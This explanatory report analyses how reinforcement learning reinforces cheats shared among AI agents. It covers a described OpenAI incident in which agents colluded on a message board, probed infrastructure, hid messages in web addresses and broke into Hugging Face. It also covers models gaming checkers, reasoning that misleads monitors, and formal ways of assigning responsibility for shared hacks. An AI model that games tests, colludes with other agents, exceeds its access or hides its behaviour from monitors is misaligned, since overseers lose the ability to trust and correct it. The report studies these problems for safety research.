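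Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. It evidently understood the problem, so inability is unlikely to explain why it didn't cheat. Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5 also never cheated in Ozer and colleagues' study, although more than 90 percent of the agents read the scripted teammate's message. When the teammate admitted cheating, the two models usually told the user in their final reports, while no other model did so in more than a fifth of its reports.

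This seems to conflict with Hu and colleagues' study, in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 usually copied the reporting trick. The newer Opus 5 copied it much less often, so Anthropic's training may have improved. But the tasks also differed, because Vaid's agents had a rule against cheating, a test that was visibly wrong and an approved way to stop, and Hu and colleagues' agents had none of these. The same model could copy the trick in Hu and colleagues' tasks and report the fault in Vaid's. Testing Opus 4.7 on Vaid's tasks and Opus 5.5 on Hu and colleagues' would show how much of the difference comes from the model.

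## How training reinforces a shared cheat

Vaid's agents copied cheats without any change to their weights. When agents share a cheat during training, however, the weight update can build it into the model. Later copies of the model may then use the cheat, or look for one, without reading anything from another agent.

### Eight attempts at an impossible task

Suppose GRPO runs eight rollouts of a task that has no honest solution, with a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing. GRPO scores each rollout relative to its group, as described earlier. If k of the eight rollouts pass, and k is neither 0 nor 8, the scores work out as

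score of a pass = √((8 − k)/k)

score of a failure = −√(k/(8 − k))

On this task, every pass is a cheat.

| Rollouts that cheat | Score of each cheat | Score of each honest failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight rollouts fail, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the task. A single cheat gets a large positive score, 2.65, because it is rare. When four rollouts cheat, each gets only 1, but their scores add up to 4, which pushes the model harder towards cheating. When seven cheat, the remaining rollout gets −2.65. If that rollout correctly reported that the task was impossible, the update makes such reports less likely.

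Once all eight cheat, the scores return to zero, but the habit remains because the weights keep the changes from earlier updates. Other tasks in the training run could still weaken the habit, for instance if the same trick fails there.

Developers often filter out tasks that give no training signal. *VeriEvol* (2026) describes a way of preparing mathematics problems for training that prioritises problems a model solves in some rollouts but not others. It drops problems the model never solves as intractable or noisy, and problems it always solves as trivial. Such a filter could make matters worse if a cheat got past the checker. It would discard an impossible task while every rollout failed, favour it once a few rollouts passed by cheating, and discard it as too easy once all of them did.

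### What a shared note adds

Without sharing, a rollout has to find the first cheat on its own. If this happens once in 1,000 attempts, only about one group in 125 will contain a cheat. If an agent instead leaves the trick where the others can read it, and each rollout has a 50 percent chance of using it, more than 99 percent of groups will contain both cheats and failures, so training will reinforce cheating in nearly every group.

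Because the score applies to the whole rollout, a pass earned by cheating also reinforces the steps before the cheat, such as searching a shared folder for notes and trusting them. The model may learn the trick, or only the habit of looking for notes. Testing the model again without the notes would help tell the two apart.

Training can also reinforce posting a cheat, though sharing lowers the agent's own score when the readers are attempting the same task. An agent that is the only one to cheat scores +2.65, but if it posts the method and three others use it, each of the four scores +1. Sharing doesn't lower the agent's score if the readers have different tasks, because GRPO compares each rollout only with others on the same task. An agent that posts a cheat and then fails its own task while others in its group pass gets a negative score. This kind of training would therefore discourage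 the self-sacrifice that some OpenAI agents showed in the July evaluation, while reinforcing exchanges that help both sides.

Experiments with single agents support parts of this account. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom) trained four open models on programming tasks with three ways to fool the tests. The training used DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, and skipped updates for groups that gave no signal. When the prompt described the tricks but asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat under most settings. When the models had only read about the tricks in earlier training documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat but the two GPT-OSS models did not. The GPT-OSS models therefore learned to cheat only when the tricks were described in their context, and a note from another agent could provide such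 a description.

Cheating also became more consistent when Golechha and colleagues switched to harder problems, of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve only about 5 percent. We would expect this from the example, because fewer honest solutions competed with the cheats. For the models that had only read the documents, the researchers also had to encourage exploration, partly by enlarging the groups, which makes it more likely that at least one rollout will contain a cheat.

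Learning to cheat sometimes affected other behaviour. In a test where a model could frame a colleague, two runs of the smaller Olmo model misbehaved 65 and 39 percent of the time, while most of its other misalignment scores were 10 percent or lower. Some of this misalignment may not have come from the cheating, since a comparison model whose environment had no working tricks also became slightly more misaligned.

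### Checkers that fail more often as training continues

A model can learn to exploit a consistent flaw in a checker, while random mistakes add noise to training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) compares the reward a model receives with the reward a perfect checker would give. The error rates stay constant when errors are random, but systematic error rates can change during training as the model learns to trigger or avoid the errors. In some runs with faulty checkers, true performance improved more slowly but eventually reached about the same level as with a perfect checker. In others it levelled off at a lower level.

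In the eight-rollout example, the checker wrongly passes none of the attempts at first, then one in eight, then half, then all of them, even though its code hasn't changed. If a developer measured its accuracy before training, the figure would therefore soon be out of date, and a shared note could make that happen faster.

*Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for agents in changing environments, reports a case in which a language model was one of the judges that set an agent's reward. The agent learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to accept bad work. Adding a general check on style stopped this. Flaws can be subtler in reasoning tasks. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) found that models exploited a checker's unstated assumptions about what counts as correct, producing answers that passed without the intended reasoning.

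### What rose during OpenAI's training

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI searched its past training for signs of the same behaviour. It used language models to review the written reasoning, actions and final outputs of millions of rollouts, and found several cases in which training had rewarded agents for going outside their task.

One agent had to recreate a software library using only a tool that compared its program's outputs with the original's. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original library, copied the library and received a high reward. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the agent's reasoning just beforehand, when it wondered whether this was a "grading integrity issue" and decided it was fine. Another agent had to make a social-media post show a particular update time, but its interface had no way to set one. It found that its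 browser had far more access to the machine than intended, and used this access to change the time. Both agents received a positive reward, so the training update made similar behaviour more likely.

The review also measured trends over training:

- **Cheating** became more common over the runs that contributed to the attack. Most of it was simple, such as finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history.
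- **Probing of infrastructure beyond the task** became more common over part of one run behind the main model in the attack.
- **Unauthorised communication** stayed at a roughly constant rate overall in one such run, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

If training rewarded all communication equally, the overall rate should have risen too. Training may have reinforced only shared answers, because they can turn a failure into a pass, while a stray note rarely affects a score. But the model was also becoming more capable, and earlier agents may have left more useful material for later ones to find. To separate these causes, OpenAI could check whether the serious forms rose mainly on tasks where they had earned reward.

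Another weakness of the measurements is that OpenAI's monitors rely partly on what models write in their reasoning. Golechha and colleagues found that this reasoning can be misleading when training penalises a model for drifting too far from the original. With a stronger penalty, one Olmo model cheated while more often writing as if it were solving the problem honestly. OpenAI's monitors would undercount the rise if its model became less open about its behaviour, and exaggerate it if the model became more open.

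### Did training with subagents create the habit?

OpenAI's official collaboration tool lets a model start a few subagents, delegate parts of the task to them and exchange information with them. OpenAI believes that the habit of working together carried over from training with this tool to unapproved channels. Typically, an agent would leave a note in a shared system as a memory aid or a test. Another agent would find it, infer that it was not alone and start using the same system to collaborate. In a hypothetical example from OpenAI, an agent hides a message in a web address, offering the answer to one test question and asking for the answer to another.

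This is plausible, but the evidence so far is mainly that the improvised collaboration resembles the official kind. Anderson also raises the possibility that ordinary training for capability teaches agents to use whatever helps them succeed, including one another. He would find that more worrying, and it would be harder to fix because changing or removing the subagent training would not remove the cause.

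Researchers could test the explanations directly by training four models from the same starting point, with the same tasks and amount of computing. They would then put each model in a new environment with a shared service that agents could write to, where the explanations predict different results.

| Training | If the collaboration tool is the cause | If rewarded leaks are the cause |
|---|---|---|
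| Tool, with sealed environments | Improvised channels are common | They are rare |
| No tool, with leaky environments | They are rare | They are common |
| Both | Common | Common |
| Neither | Rare | Rare |

If both causes contribute, the model trained with both should improvise most. If the model trained with neither improvises just as often, both explanations are wrong, and the behavior might come from training on human text. Nobody has published such a test.

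OpenAI could look for weaker evidence in its existing records. If the subagent explanation is right, improvised collaboration should have been rare before training with subagents began and more common in models that had more of that training. Evidence from other companies would help too. Claude Mythos 5 misbehaved in AISI's tests, where some agents also reused resources that earlier agents had left. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains with subagents as well, and suggests confirming this. If a model trained without subagents built message boards just as readily, that would count against OpenAI's explanation.

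### Three ways to reward agents that work together

Anderson expects multi-agent training to become more common as companies give agents larger tasks, and he compares the incentives in three kinds of it. Suppose agent A knows a cheat that will pass its test and agent B does not. A pass is worth 1 and a failure 0.

| Training | A's reward if it keeps the cheat to itself | A's reward if it shares |
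|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative:** both receive the team's average | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Relative performance:** each receives its lead over the other | 1 | 0 |
| **Competitive:** agents that pass split a prize of 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Cooperative training rewards A for sharing and B for accepting what A offers. Anderson worries that agents may learn to defer to a group so readily that they abandon their own task for one the group assigns. Limits on time and text also reward short messages, which may become harder for people to understand. If these habits carry over to unofficial channels, agents will be more likely to collude there.

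Relative-performance training gives A a reason to hide the cheat. Hiding it would slow its spread but also make it harder for designers to find. Anderson expects agents to disguise their work and claim credit they have not earned. Cooperative training can produce lazy agents, and Anderson also expects free-riding when rewards depend on apparent contribution, since appearing useful may take an agent less effort than doing useful work.

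In competitive training, A has a reason to keep the real cheat to itself and perhaps to mislead B. Anderson expects agents to come into conflict and try to gain power over one another, as in Vending-Bench Arena. He also warns that an agent trained to resist manipulation by rivals may hold its current goal more firmly and become harder for people to correct.

These are forecasts, and no experiment has yet compared the three kinds of training on the same tasks. The toy figures also leave out the fact that copies of one model share their weights, which matters in practice. If A keeps a trick to itself, the trick spreads more slowly within a task, but if training rewards A for using it, B still becomes more likely to use it after the update.

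OpenAI plans to train against several of these problems and is adding more graders that assess how an agent completed a task and reward it for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In the eight-rollout example, suppose four rollouts cheat, three fail and one correctly reports that the task is impossible. If the report now earns 1, it scores about +0.77 instead of −1. The cheats also score +0.77, so the new reward no longer penalises the honest report, but it doesn't discourage cheating unless the grader can recognise the cheats too. If the grader can and gives them 0, the honest report is the only success and scores +2.65.

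OpenAI is also building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Anderson doubts that adding another language model as a grader will be enough. He argues that as long as bad behaviour is associated with high reward, agents are under pressure to do it more subtly or to help one another hide it. That risk depends on how often the grader misses the behaviour, since a cheat it reliably catches no longer earns the reward.

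### Why some traits spread in training

A trait can become more common in training without contributing to success. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, four pass by cheating and score +1, and four fail and score −1. If three of the cheating rollouts and one of the failures are terse, the terse rollouts' average score is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4, or +0.5. The update favours terseness even though terseness had no effect on the result. Chance associations like this tend to cancel out over many groups, but a lasting association would not.

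Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring such pressures. It describes in numbers which features of training make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it on several training set-ups and models. They aim to explain why models become misaligned using measurements instead of loose arguments, so that developers can change whatever part of the training favours a bad trait.

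The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake. To see why this might happen, suppose a developer divides 10,000 rollouts evenly among environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn reward in 1,000 rollouts if there are 10 environments, but in only 100 if there are 100. A general habit, such as working out what the grader will accept, can earn reward in all 10,000 either way. Looking for other agents' notes could be such a habit if many environments share a channel.

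*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simplified mathematical model. Even if reward-seeking reasoning is very rare at the start, enough variety in training can make it dominant. Each tenfold drop in the starting rate multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor, so the boundary for dominance is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI earlier took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning and used invented documents to teach each version that its grader wanted one thing and that another authority, such as its users, wanted something else. Later versions sided with the grader more often. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. This was a single replication done during a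 training course, and Olmo's training may differ from o3's in ways that matter, but the result suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce a reward-seeker.

Traits may also pass from one generation of models to the next. Anderson says accounts of the Hugging Face attack will almost certainly end up in future models' training data, which could make those models more likely to form such groups. He does not expect one incident to have a large effect, but thinks repeated incidents could add up.

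### Helping and hindering as a way to steer training

In the terseness example, the association between style and success was accidental. *Social Sanction Gaming gives Multi-Agent AIs Powerful Control over their Reinforcement* (Khoriaty and Riché, 2026) suggests that an agent could create such an association on purpose. In social sanction gaming, agents help rollouts whose behaviour they like or hinder those whose behaviour they dislike. This affects which rollouts earn reward, and so which behaviour training reinforces.

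Suppose eight rollouts need a missing file, and an agent working on a different task has a copy. That agent gives the file only to the four rollouts that share some attitude it favours. Those four pass and score +1, while the others fail and score −1. The update then makes the attitude more common, although the attitude did nothing to solve the task. This can happen even if the grader works perfectly, since the four successful rollouts may have completed the task honestly once they had the file.

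An agent could also try to influence its own training by deliberately avoiding behaviour it does not want reinforced, but it may lose reward by doing so. Khoriaty and Riché argue that an agent may lose very little reward through social sanction gaming, so training would hardly discourage it. In the example, the helper with the file has a different task, and withholding the file does not change its own reward. They add that in planned multi-agent training this depends on how the developers set the rewards. If all eight rollouts and the helper shared a team reward, withholding the file would lower the helper's reward too.

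Khoriaty and Riché call their argument "conceptual and speculative". To steer training in this way, an agent would have to interact with other rollouts during training, recognise the behaviour it wanted to promote and control something that affected whether those rollouts succeeded. It would also have to do this often enough to outweigh all other influences on the update. OpenAI's agents met some of these conditions, since they exchanged answers and data across rollouts in training, but OpenAI describes them as trying to complete tasks rather than to shape future models.

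A shared record can have a similar effect without any such plan. If notes help only the agents that search places they were not meant to search, those agents pass more often and training reinforces the searching. Evidence that a trait spread among agents that received help is therefore not enough to show social sanction gaming. To test for it, researchers could give one agent a useful resource, vary the other agents' attitudes but not their need for it, and check whether the first agent favours those with certain attitudes. They could then train on the resulting rollouts to see whether the favouritism is strong enough to change the model.

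## Which agent is responsible for a shared hack

A developer who wants training to discourage a shared hack has to decide whose score to lower. If one agent found the trick, another posted it and a third used it to pass a test, "the responsible agent" could mean any of them, because the phrase covers at least four questions:

- Who caused the hack?
- How much did each agent contribute to it?
- Who knew that it was a hack?
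- Who should answer for it, for example by paying for the damage?

An agent can cause a hack without knowing it, for example when a coding agent runs a teammate's script, thinking it is an ordinary test helper. A company may have to pay for damage it didn't want or foresee. Formal tools exist for the first three questions, but they give different answers even in a very small case.

Suppose agents A and B independently post the same exploit on a shared board. Agent C reads the board and uses the exploit to pass a test. Either post would have been enough for C, but C would not have found the exploit alone. The outcome is 1 if the hack happens and 0 otherwise.

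### Causes

Courts often use the but-for test, under which an action is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. C's action passes, but neither A's post nor B's does, because C could still have read the other one. Under this test, neither post caused the hack, even though there would have been no hack without any posts. The test works better on sets of actions, since the two posts together are a but-for cause.

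In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern use a more permissive definition of causation that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl. Roughly, an action is a cause if the outcome would have depended on it under some hypothetical change to the other facts. If B had not posted, the hack would have depended on A's post, so A's post is a cause. By the same reasoning, B's post is also a cause.

### Contributions

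Credit assignment in multi-agent training has its own version of the but-for test. An agent's difference reward is the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received if that agent had done something else:

Dᵢ = R(a) − R(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

Here a is the joint action, a₋ᵢ is the other agents' part of it, and cᵢ is a default action for agent i, such as doing nothing. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) traces this measure to work by Wolpert and Tumer in 1999. Tumer and a colleague later calculated it for air traffic by running their simulator once more for each agent. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies the same principle to training by removing one agent at a time and comparing the results, instead of giving every agent the same reward.

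The difference rewards in the example are 0 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C when silence is the default. A developer who used them to penalise the hack would penalise only C and would not discourage posting cheats.

A's difference reward depends on the choice of default action, which *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) warns can be problematic. Suppose C would have refused the exploit if anyone had warned against it. If the default for A is to post a warning, A's difference reward rises from 0 to 1, although the facts are the same. The formula also holds the other agents' actions fixed. If B copied A's post, then without that post B would have had nothing to copy and the hack would not have happened, but the formula keeps B's copy in place and A's difference reward is still 0.

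Removing an agent can also leave the others in a situation they were never trained for. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) tested difference rewards on a team in which several agents each describe one region of a scan and another combines the descriptions. Removing one description measured both the contribution of the agent that wrote it and how well the combining agent handled a missing description, which was unfamiliar to it.

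The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, avoids giving both posters zero by considering every order in which the agents could join. Each agent gets the average of what it adds on arrival. For n agents, its share is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every group S without agent i, |S| is the size of the group, and v is the outcome when only that group acts. Three agents can arrive in six orders. C completes the hack whenever at least one poster is already there, which happens in four of them. A completes it only in the order C, A, B, and B only in the order C, B, A. The shares are therefore 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3.

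Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, recommend the Shapley value for dividing blame because it is the only rule that meets three conditions. The agents' shares add up to the group's total blame, the shares don't depend on the agents' names, and an agent's share never falls when its contribution to every possible group stays the same or rises.

Chockler and Halpern measure how close an action came to being decisive. An action's degree of responsibility is

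1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the action. If the action is not a cause, the degree is 0. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each winning vote has a degree of 1. In the board example, A's post becomes decisive after one change, the removal of B's, so A has a degree of 1/2. B has the same, and C has 1.

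| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **But-for cause, taken singly** | No | No | Yes |
| **Difference reward** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Shapley value** | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| **Degree of responsibility** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The degrees of responsibility add up to 2 rather than 1, so they would be a poor basis for dividing a bill. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) objects that they also ignore how many of the groups that could produce the outcome include a given agent. However, they can be compared across cases, while Shapley values can only be compared between agents within one case.

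Both measures shrink for each poster as more agents post the same thing. With ten posters, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/10 and a Shapley value of 1/110, while C's Shapley value rises to 10/11. If penalties followed either measure, a poster could reduce its own penalty by persuading others to post too.

### If C read only one post

Suppose both posts were on the board but C read only A's. A's post led to the hack, so it seems A should get more of the responsibility than B. Whether the measures agree depends on what C would have done without A's post. The table lists the results for A, B and C, in that order.

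| Measure | C would have gone on to read B's post | C would have stopped looking |
|---|---|---|
| **Difference reward** | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| **Shapley value** | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| **Degree of responsibility** | 1/2 or 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |

If C would have stopped looking, B's post has no effect, and every measure gives the same result for A and C. If C would have gone on to read B's post, the difference rewards and Shapley values are the same as before. They depend only on which agents' contributions could have produced the hack, so B gets a Shapley value of 1/6 even though nobody read its post.

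Chockler and Halpern's definition takes account of the route. They use a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy's hadn't, but his throw is not a cause because her rock broke it. B is in Billy's position, so B's degree of responsibility is 0. A's degree depends on which contingencies we allow. If we hold fixed that C did not read B's post, A's post is decisive without any other change, so A's degree is 1. But if C would certainly have gone on to read B's post, that contingency is unrealistic. We then have to remove B's post instead, which counts as one change and makes A's degree 1/2.

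A log might show which post C read, but it cannot show on its own what C would have done if it had not read that post.

### Decisions made in sequence

In a long run, changing one action changes what other agents see and therefore what they do next. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) extended these ideas to cooperating agents that act repeatedly on partial information. Its framework gives each agent an information state, which contains whatever the agent relies on to choose its actions.

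In one of their examples, an assassin has two chances to poison a glass of water and will use the second only if the water is not yet poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, and the victim dies. Preventing that act alone would not have saved the victim, because the assassin would have acted at the second chance. The smallest but-for cause is therefore poisoning the water at the first chance together with not poisoning it at the second, although "not poisoning" is an odd cause of death by poison.

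The new definition splits such a minimal set of actions in two. An action is part of the cause if the agent would have had the same information state in the hypothetical case. If the agent would have had different information, the action is part of a contingency, which the analysis holds fixed without blaming anyone for it. Here only the first poisoning remains as the cause.

The responsibility formula then considers all the causes of an outcome instead of only the most favourable one:

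responsibility of agent i = Σ b_c (m_c / k_c) / Σ b_c

For each cause c, m_c is the number of agent i's actions in it. The number k_c is the combined size of the cause and its contingency, excluding agent i's actions in the contingency. The weight b_c sets how much cause c counts.

The board example has two minimal causes, C's use of the exploit and the pair of posts by A and B. With equal weights, A and B each get (0 + 1/2)/2 = 1/4, and C gets (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2. Like the Shapley value, however, this method ignores which post C actually read. If C read only A's post but would have read B's had A's been missing, stopping the hack by removing posts would still require removing both, so B keeps its 1/4.

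The new formula leaves out an agent's own contingencies, so being willing to try again doesn't reduce its responsibility. Under Chockler and Halpern's formula, an assassin who would have tried again has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, while one who would have given up has a degree of 1. Under the new formula, both have a degree of 1. Likewise, an agent that would have reposted a deleted exploit is no less responsible for its first post.

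When credit is used for learning, an action may get less of it if the policy would have taken that action anyway. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) lists this as a desirable property of credit. It helps identify which choices changed the result, but using it to assign responsibility would excuse a model that cheats by habit.

The choice of definition strongly affects how much responsibility each agent is assigned. In simulations of the card game Goofspiel, Triantafyllou and colleagues found that correcting for the problems they had identified changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by up to 50 to 112 percent in total, depending on the method. The calculations also require much more computation as agents are added, because the number of possible groups rises from eight with three agents to more than a billion with 30. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally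 Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, therefore look for causes using the kind of tree search found in game-playing programs.

### What each agent knew

None of these measures depends on whether an agent knew what it was doing. Chockler and Halpern reserve the word "blame" for a measure that does. An action's degree of blame is its expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent believed before it acted:

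blame = Σ (probability of a situation) × (degree of responsibility in that situation)

In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks every rifle is equally likely to be the live one, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose that before posting, A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that nobody will use the exploit, a 30 percent chance that someone will use it when only A has posted it, and a 10 percent chance that someone will use it when A and one other agent have posted it. A's degree of blame is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2, or 0.35. C's blame is 1 if it knows that the exploit will cheat the test, but 0 if it is sure that the posted code is a harmless test helper, even though its responsibility is still 1.

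This would make ignorance a complete excuse, so Chockler and Halpern also allow the calculation to use the beliefs an agent should have had. A doctor who does not know that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure may have no blame given her own beliefs, but a great deal given the beliefs of a doctor who had read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure.

Even the first version is hard to apply to a language model. Hu and colleagues' model described its own hacks as safeguards, and it may or may not have known what it was doing. An agent can also lose its knowledge. When OpenAI's containers reset, the agents inside returned to an earlier state of memory, but the messages they had posted stayed on the board. An agent could then honestly deny knowing about an exploit it had posted itself.

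### A coder with a plan and a router with a pass rate

When a planner tells a coder to cheat and the coder does so, either could have prevented the hack. If the coder would not have cheated without the plan, each has a difference reward of 1, a Shapley value of 1/2 and a degree of responsibility of 1. These measures do not distinguish between the two agents, so what each one knew matters. Of the two planners in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, one was usually open about the cheating and the other sometimes disguised it. A coder that follows an open plan has little excuse, but its blame for following a disguised one depends on whether a competent programmer would have recognised the trick.

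Following the plan is also a weaker excuse for a coder if other coders refused. Given one attempt with the openly cheating planner, Claude Opus 5 produced a confirmed hack on only 0.2 percent of problems, the lowest rate of any coder tested.

The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much each party contributed to a failure. The table shows the percentage of problems with at least one confirmed hack.

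| Coder | One attempt | Coder retries, plan fixed | Coder retries, planner revises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.0 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.7 | 15.1 | 15.7 |

For Llama, most of the increase came when the planner could revise its advice, while for Gemini, nearly all of it came from the coder's own retries under the original plan. A rule that always assigned most of the responsibility to the same agent, whether planner or coder, would be wrong for one of these pairs.

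A router, or orchestrator, contributes less directly to a hack when it gives a task to the agent with the best pass rate and that agent cheats. Suppose any other coder would have worked honestly, and the cheater had the best rate only because it had cheated earlier. Any one of three changes would then have prevented the hack: a different choice by the router, honest work by the cheater this time, or honest work by the cheater earlier. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives the router's choice and each of the cheater's two actions a degree of responsibility of 1. The formula by Triantafyllou and colleagues, with equal weights, gives the cheater 2/3 and the router 1/3, because two of the three causes are the cheater's actions.

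That is closer to most people's intuition, but the router is not entirely blameless for relying on false figures. Hu and colleagues' routers could also see each agent's earlier code, so they could have discovered that the pass rate was misleading. Whoever asked them to rely on a leaky test is also partly responsible.

### The coordinator in the OpenAI case

The main organiser on the OpenAI agents' message board sent hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that its share of all assignments fell from about 20 percent on July 9 to about 5 percent by July 11. Recipients often passed work on, so its influence spread further than its own messages. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, 9 had at some point received an assignment that could be traced to it. With such a small sample, the true share could plausibly be between about 17 and 48 percent.

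These figures measure the organiser's reach rather than its contribution. Many agents were already working on the same projects when it arrived, and some might have done the same work without an assignment. Other organisers became more active as this one's share fell, which suggests that the group could partly replace it. Its difference reward might therefore be low, for the same reason as A's in the board example.

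In the attack on Hugging Face, the agent that had started the board seems to have prompted the search for login credentials, after it came across a restricted dataset that it wanted to see. Other agents found the credentials and worked out how to break in. The main organiser sent some assignments once the attack was under way, hoping to find a link to the programs its own group was supposed to break into, and seems to have lost interest when nobody found one. It was not a main organiser of this attack, so it would be inaccurate to call it the ringleader of the whole affair.

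A better estimate would follow the effect of one assignment through all the later actions and events it caused. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this in a simulated hospital where a clinician and an AI system treat a patient together. In one failed treatment, overriding the AI at a certain step would have given an estimated 82 percent chance of success. About 46 percent of this effect came from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and the rest from direct changes in the patient's condition. The method then uses Shapley values to divide the agents' share of the effect between them.

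Applied to the message board, the method could show how much of an assignment's effect depended on the agents that passed it on. But it needs a causal model of how each agent would have responded, and several models can fit the same record but give different predictions of what would have happened otherwise. Rerunning the agents would help, but OpenAI has deactivated the main model and closed it to research.

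### One model, many copies

Nearly all the agents in the attack were copies of one model, so one could argue that there was only one culprit. Because the copies had the same weights, whatever made one of them cheat was probably present in all of them. Anderson warns that such failures are correlated, meaning that when one copy goes wrong in some situation, others are likely to as well.

The credit each agent gets depends on whether we count copies of a model as one agent or several. Suppose A and B are copies of one model and we treat them as a single agent. Removing that agent removes both posts, so its difference reward is 1, while A and B had 0 each when counted separately. Its Shapley value is 1/2, up from a combined 1/3 for A and B. If C is also a copy, the model gets all the credit.

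The copies differed in ways that affected what each one knew and chose. Each had its own task, budget and context. One refused to join the attack and another vetoed an email, while other copies with the same weights broke into servers. The agents also treated one another as individuals. By July 13, at least 19 of them had posted keys for signing their messages.

Whether to treat the copy or the model as the responsible agent seems to depend on what the answer is for. An operator who wants to shut down a leak or trace an exploit needs to know which copy acted. A developer who wants to change the tendency to cheat has to change the weights, which changes every later copy, including copies of the agent that refused, so for that purpose the responsible agent is the model. Differences between copies are still useful to the developer because they show which situations bring out the tendency.

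### Whether a group can be responsible

Sometimes no member of a group seems responsible, although the group plainly is. Friedenberg and Halpern describe 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if at least 10 of them overfish. Each expects at least 10 others to overfish, so he sees no point in holding back, and the fish die out. A measure of blame based on one person's power to change the outcome gives each fisherman a score close to 0, because each correctly believed that his own choice would make no difference.

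Friedenberg and Halpern start instead with what the group could have done together. Group blame is

δ × (N − c)/N

where δ is how much less likely the bad outcome would have been if the group had coordinated, c is the extra cost of coordinating, and N sets how heavily cost counts. If the fishermen share no language, c is high and the group has little blame. If they could easily have agreed on a limit, it has a lot. The Shapley value then divides the group's blame among its members.

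This division has a strange result for bystanders. Suppose that, during the Hugging Face attack, an alert from any one agent would have cut the chance of serious damage from 90 to 20 percent, at a cost of a fifth of N. The group's blame is 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, and so is the blame of any agent considered alone. But dividing the group's 0.56 equally among 700 agents leaves each with 0.0008, so an agent that could have raised the alarm is almost blameless because the other 699 kept quiet too.

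Friedenberg and Halpern mention a reply from the philosopher David Cooper, who argued in 1968 that collective responsibility cannot always be divided. He compared it to a stew, whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, not from a fixed amount supplied by each. On this view, it is a mistake to insist that individual shares add up to the whole. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) proposes a rule that relaxes this requirement to gain other properties.

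The parcel loop described earlier may well be a case like Cooper's stew. The Shapley value gives each agent half of the 88 points that the double loop adds, but neither loop earns anything extra without the other. Anderson suggests that we could similarly regard the OpenAI agents' "swarm" as an agent in its own right, less aligned than its members. The investigators found that the board made possible things that even long-running single agents probably could not have achieved, which gives this view some support.

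A group of this kind can explain a hack, but it is hard to hold responsible for one. It has no money, and a developer can retrain only the models its members run on. It is also unclear when such a group ends. After July 13, later agents found the board and adopted its method of signing messages, although most of the original members had stopped running by then.

### The people behind the environment

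Companies and engineers can be held accountable for a hack in ways that agents cannot, and in the OpenAI case they also created many of the conditions for it. OpenAI provided the shared server, set the impossible tasks and trained the agents to collaborate. It also switched off safeguards that, in its own later tests, made break-ins far rarer.

The formal tools can include these choices. If the board example includes an operator whose decision to leave the board open was necessary for the hack, the operator has a difference reward of 1 and a degree of responsibility of 1, the same as C. The Shapley values become 1/12 for A, 1/12 for B, 5/12 for C and 5/12 for the operator. C's share falls from 2/3 to 5/12 although C's actions are the same. Presenting shares of responsibility for the agents alone is therefore a choice to leave the operator out.

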